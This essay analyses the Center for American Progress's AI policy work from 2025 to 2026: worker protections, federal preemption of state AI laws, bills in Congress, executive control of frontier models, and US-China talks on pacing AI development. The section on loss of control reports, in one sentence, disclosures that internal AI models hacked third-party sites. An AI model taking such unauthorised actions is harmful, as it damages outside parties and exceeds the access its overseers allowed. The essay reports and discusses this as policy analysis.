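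Critics do not think this amounts to protection. In *Don't Be Fooled by Trump's Plan to Reskill Workers*, Hanna, Park and Song (2025) found the worker-friendly language surprising given what they saw as a massive rollback of rules on algorithmic discrimination and other harms. The Economic Policy Institute objected that the plan contained nothing on workplace rights, surveillance or algorithmic discrimination. Josh Boxerman of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, told The Guardian that the worry is about worse jobs as well as fewer jobs. He cited productivity pressure on Amazon's warehouse workers and the algorithms that manage Uber and Lyft drivers.

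The two sides are mostly discussing different issues. Vance's promise is about whether people will have well-paid work in an economy with more AI, and retraining might help with that. Boxerman is concerned with what employers may do to people who already have jobs. Removing the Biden guidance does not disprove Vance's promise, but the promise does not address Boxerman's complaint, because a course in AI literacy does little for a worker whose employer uses software to set her pace or recommend her dismissal.

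Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported that lax federal oversight was pushing unions to negotiate safeguards in their own contracts. Union leaders criticised parts of the AI framework Trump released in March 2026, including his call for Congress to overturn state AI rules. However, the framework's proposal to protect workers' names, images and likenesses could help unions in bargaining.

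CAP's charge that people lost protection is therefore right about notice, opt-outs and bias checks in federal AI, and about the advice employers no longer get. It is overstated if it means that the repeal left workers without legal rights, or that Biden had given them many new ones. Before the repeal, CAP had worked on a joint report, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, which traced the harms of workplace AI to workers' weak bargaining power and inadequate protections on the job. If that is correct, restoring every Biden document would leave most of the problem in place.

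## What the Center has asked of Congress and the states since the repeal

After the repeal, CAP could expect little from the White House. It again asked Congress to legislate, which it had always said would be necessary, and it defended the states, which were already passing their own AI laws. These aims can conflict, because if Congress writes national rules for AI, it may also stop states from having stricter ones.

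### Preemption, moratoriums and the 99 to 1 vote

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A moratorium temporarily bans states from passing or enforcing laws, and Congress can impose one without setting a federal standard to replace them. CAP prefers a federal floor, a national minimum of protection that states may exceed.

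Suppose a state forbids employers to let software fire anyone unless a human makes the decision. Congress is considering a weaker national rule, under which the employer need only tell the worker that software was involved. The employer's duties in that state would depend on what Congress did:

| What Congress passes | Must the employer tell the worker? | Must a human decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The national rule as a floor | Yes | Yes |
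| The national rule, with preemption of stricter state laws | Yes | No |
| A moratorium with no national rule | No | Not until the moratorium ends |

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. CAP warned in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) that it would nullify existing laws as well as block new ones. The budget procedure, reconciliation, lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied his version to federal broadband grants. He presented the condition as applying to $500 million of new money, but CAP thought the wording probably covered the whole $42.5 billion programme, so a state that kept its AI laws could have put far more funding at risk.

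Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then turned against it, saying it could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill and then passed the bill.

The margin makes the opposition look firmer than it was. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025), CAP's senior policy analyst on the subject, attributed the defeat to bad drafting and the awkward workarounds needed to satisfy the budget rules, rather than to a near-unanimous belief in state regulation. What House Republican leaders did next supported her view. By November 2025, when she published her report, they were considering attaching the measure to the annual defence bill, though that attempt also failed.

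### What Alvarez asked Congress to do

Alvarez wanted Congress to start by banning the most dangerous uses of AI and setting rules for other high-risk ones. The safeguards she considered urgent included limits on abusive surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic pricing. Some states had already begun, including New Hampshire and Oregon, which had banned police from using real-time facial recognition and similar tools in public spaces without a warrant.

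She also asked for a comprehensive privacy law, because data collection rules determine what companies can feed into their AI systems. She wanted Congress to call state officials who had passed AI laws to testify about what was working. She said Congress never did this during the moratorium fight. This last request would be the easiest of the four to meet, and it would be useful whichever side is right about preemption.

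Alvarez took the Clean Air Act as her model for the relationship between federal and state law. Federal standards set a baseline, and states keep the authority to go further. California used that authority to adopt stricter rules for cars and trucks, and more than a dozen other states copied them.

The comparison only partly supports her case. The Clean Air Act lets states set tougher limits for most factories and power plants, but it generally preempts state standards for new vehicles. California needs a federal waiver to set its own, and other states may choose only between California's standards and the federal ones. Alvarez herself noted that California's rules had the backing of a waiver "until recently". The factory model is closer to what she wants, because an AI law on the vehicle model would leave stricter state rules dependent on whoever held power in Washington.

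Alvarez's objections to the text of the moratorium are stronger. Cruz and his House colleagues defined terms such as "AI system" and "automated decision system" so broadly that they could cover almost any computational tool. The moratorium would have blocked laws that "regulate" AI while sparing laws that "facilitate" it, although one statute can easily do both. Private parties could have sued to enforce the ban, so a state might have spent years in court over a law that legislators had not considered an AI law. If only the federal government could sue, Alvarez expected that states would seek its approval before legislating and that a new administration could reverse its decision.

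The Senate version also lacked the House's exemption for criminal law. Utah had recently extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and Alvarez thought the moratorium could have stopped prosecutors from using the expanded definition. She also called the moratorium unconstitutional under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. That argument is persuasive for rules on how a state's own judges use AI, but much less so for rules on commercial products, since Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and often uses it to preempt state law.

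Alvarez wrote that preemption can be appropriate if Congress draws it narrowly and pairs it with strong federal protections, and she cited two failed privacy bills that would have displaced some state laws and preserved others. She also conceded that small firms' worries about complying with different state laws "may not be baseless", but argued that large companies would gain at least as much from a moratorium, since they could afford to comply but would prefer less scrutiny. This may be true, but it doesn't address the small firms' costs.

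### Conner and the order of December 2025

With Congress unable to agree, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considered "onerous". He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, the Commerce Secretary to identify them, and agencies to consider withholding certain grants from states that had them.

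Adam Conner, who had written CAP's request for the Biden order, replied in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* (2025). He pointed out that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order, and that Trump had not technically claimed to. The order's force lay in its threat, because even a state that expected to win in court would face months or years of litigation and uncertainty over its grants, which might deter its legislators.

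The administration mainly argued that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down some state laws on this ground, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject, under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. Conner traced the argument's use against AI laws to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also quoted the research group LawAI, which had found the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in a leaked draft.

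He also pointed out that the order did not protect state child safety laws or local data centre rules from lawsuits by the task force, although David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said they were safe. The order exempted them only from the legislation that Trump planned to recommend to Congress.

Conner urged states of both parties to sue jointly and seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block Trump's order while the case went on. He told them to keep legislating in the meantime against the abuses people worry about most, such as "being fired autonomously by an algorithm". He wrote that a federal framework "may or may not" eventually include preemption, but that preemption without a framework would be a dangerous mistake.

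The order's first test came in Colorado, whose 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination had not yet taken effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court fully blocked enforcement three days later. By June, Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, and Jung expected the governor to sign it.

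Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counted this as the task force's first win. It is weak evidence about the administration's legal theory, because Colorado had stopped defending its timetable before the court acted and was rewriting the law anyway. It better supports Conner's view of how the order would work, since Colorado gave up enforcement within weeks and the federal government did not have to win a contested ruling.

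### The case for one national standard

Some of the pressure for a single standard comes from groups not allied with Trump. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, called in June 2025 for a three-year moratorium to give Congress time to write a federal framework. In *New PPI Report Recommends Three-Year Moratorium on State-Level AI Regulation*, its analyst Fung (2025) counted more than 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in the previous year. He argued that conflicting laws would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, and that the country was repeating its failure on data privacy, where Congress never passed a general law.

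Conner, of CAP, replied that few AI bills had become law. Alvarez, also of CAP, blamed the patchwork on the industry, which had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given it uniform rules. She also thought real conflicts between states would push Congress to resolve them, as it did in the 1990s with Section 230, after courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for what users posted.

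The first reply is fair as a correction to the numbers, but a few laws in large states can matter more than hundreds of bills. California and New York both passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025, and a company is unlikely to build a separate model for each. The argument about privacy bills works well against the largest companies but doesn't apply to a start-up that had no lobbyists at the time. Waiting until Congress feels the pressure means somebody has to bear the burden of the conflict in the meantime.

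On 20 March 2026 the White House published the four-page framework that Trump had promised in December, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with one national standard. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that states could still enforce laws of general application and use zoning to decide where data centres go. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House also wanted to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency.

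Supporters of the White House AI framework thought it met the main objection to the 2025 moratorium. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus, formed since that fight, against preemption without a national framework, and welcomed the White House document as an outline of one. Conner had set the same condition in December, so the two sides now disagree mainly about what counts as a framework. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* found the White House version "thin on details".

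CAP responded with an online event on 29 April 2026 called *Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward*. In the invitation, CAP described the legislation the administration and Congress were pursuing as "focused almost entirely" on preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), the speakers feared that a national standard would cap protections and weaken existing safeguards for workers and consumers. The March framework offers too little to meet Alvarez's test, which requires minimum standards, oversight and substantive safeguards in return for preemption. Its limit on liability benefits developers, and without a regulator it is unclear who would provide oversight.

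### The bills before Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise on 4 June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency, audits and preemption as its key provisions. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quoted a safety group that complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

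Two weeks later, more than 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the bill. Demand Progress, which organised the letter, said in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) that the act would prevent states from regulating AI. That overstates the bill's scope, since the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the draft as preempting "certain" state laws for a limited time.

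CAP's list of its AI work includes no article or report on the draft between June and October 2026. The draft would partly meet Alvarez's criteria. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would give the public some federal protection in exchange for the authority states would lose. But states could not set stricter rules in the areas it covered for three years, so the federal rules would not be a floor.

In a September 2026 report for CAP, Alvarez and Conner called Cruz's SANDBOX Act a Trojan horse for deregulation. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results, and Alvarez had mentioned Utah's as a reasonable light-touch experiment. Cruz's version is much broader. By Alvarez's account, it would allow the suspension of any federal rule that AI companies identified as an obstacle to developing or deploying their systems. The Senate Commerce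 Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the bill simplifies regulation "while preserving accountability".

None of this was close to becoming law when Congress recessed for the midterm elections. In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before November was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The elections improved the prospects for regulation somewhat. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought they could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute saw an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members but noted that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto.

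Congress could also form more than one majority on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, who want to constrain technology companies, with a coalition of pragmatists from both parties, who want faster adoption. CAP's programme has more in common with the first. Blackburn's part in the 2025 vote shows how such an alliance can work.

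### A president's power over frontier models

By the summer of 2026, CAP was objecting to too much federal control over AI as well as too little. In June, Trump ordered an officially voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Conner argued in August, in the CAP article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

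He cited two cases as evidence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

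This is good evidence that a leading developer would find it hard to refuse the testing, even if it is described as optional. Conner acknowledged that he inferred "licensing" from a series of separate steps. He also accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but he objected to a president holding such power in secret and without limits. As a hypothetical example, he said an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election.

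Conner asked Congress to hold hearings and then write a law for frontier models. The law might give the president temporary power to restrict a model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. In 2023 Conner and Megan Shahi had asked for legal authority to turn off a dangerous system. He still wants something like it, but three years later he is much more worried about who would use it. He called two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, "early attempts" to address some of these issues, which is short of an endorsement.

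### From rights and work to loss of control?

In September 2026, Conner and two of CAP's foreign policy specialists, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, published a CAP paper on the risk that humans could lose control of advanced AI, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*. It came out before planned talks between the US and Chinese governments. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

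The paper proposes five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from commercial competition;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a statement by Trump and President Xi Jinping.

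None of these would require either country to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, had already dismissed a pause, saying China would not join one. Conner and his colleagues replied that talks need only self-interest, not trust, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos in China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That is a reasonable case for talking, but it does not answer critics who say that nobody could verify an actual slowdown, and they leave verification for later. The talks seem to have brought little. In a scorecard published on 1 October, CAP judged that Trump had failed to secure meaningful wins on AI or several other subjects.

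Late in 2026 CAP appealed to Congress again in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), proposing a committee that would bring together members of both chambers for a particular task. CAP identifies the danger in the paper's full title as automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors, and in the summary describes the potential threat to the world as "significant and time-sensitive". About a month earlier Zoë Baird, who has co-written CAP papers on pricing, made a related proposal outside CAP. Her *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) called for a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government, and cited the 9/11 Commission as a precedent.

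Conner's April 2023 report for CAP mentioned "runaway artificial general intelligence", but only as one item in a long list. By late 2026, loss of control was the main subject of a report and the reason for a proposed committee of Congress. Conner's own writing has shifted the most. His CAP work from August to October 2026 was largely about frontier models and the government's power over them.

CAP as a whole has taken up a new subject more than it has changed its existing positions. In September 2026, Shahi, Baird and the economist Jared Bernstein urged the Federal Trade Commission to restrict surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. In October, Aurelia Glass argued for sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one employer at a time, to protect workers whose jobs AI may change or eliminate.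 That proposal deals more directly with workers' weak bargaining power than anything in the Biden order did. Conner, too, wrote in August that rules for frontier models would not be enough to win back public trust, and asked Congress to ban the most harmful uses of AI and address job losses as well.
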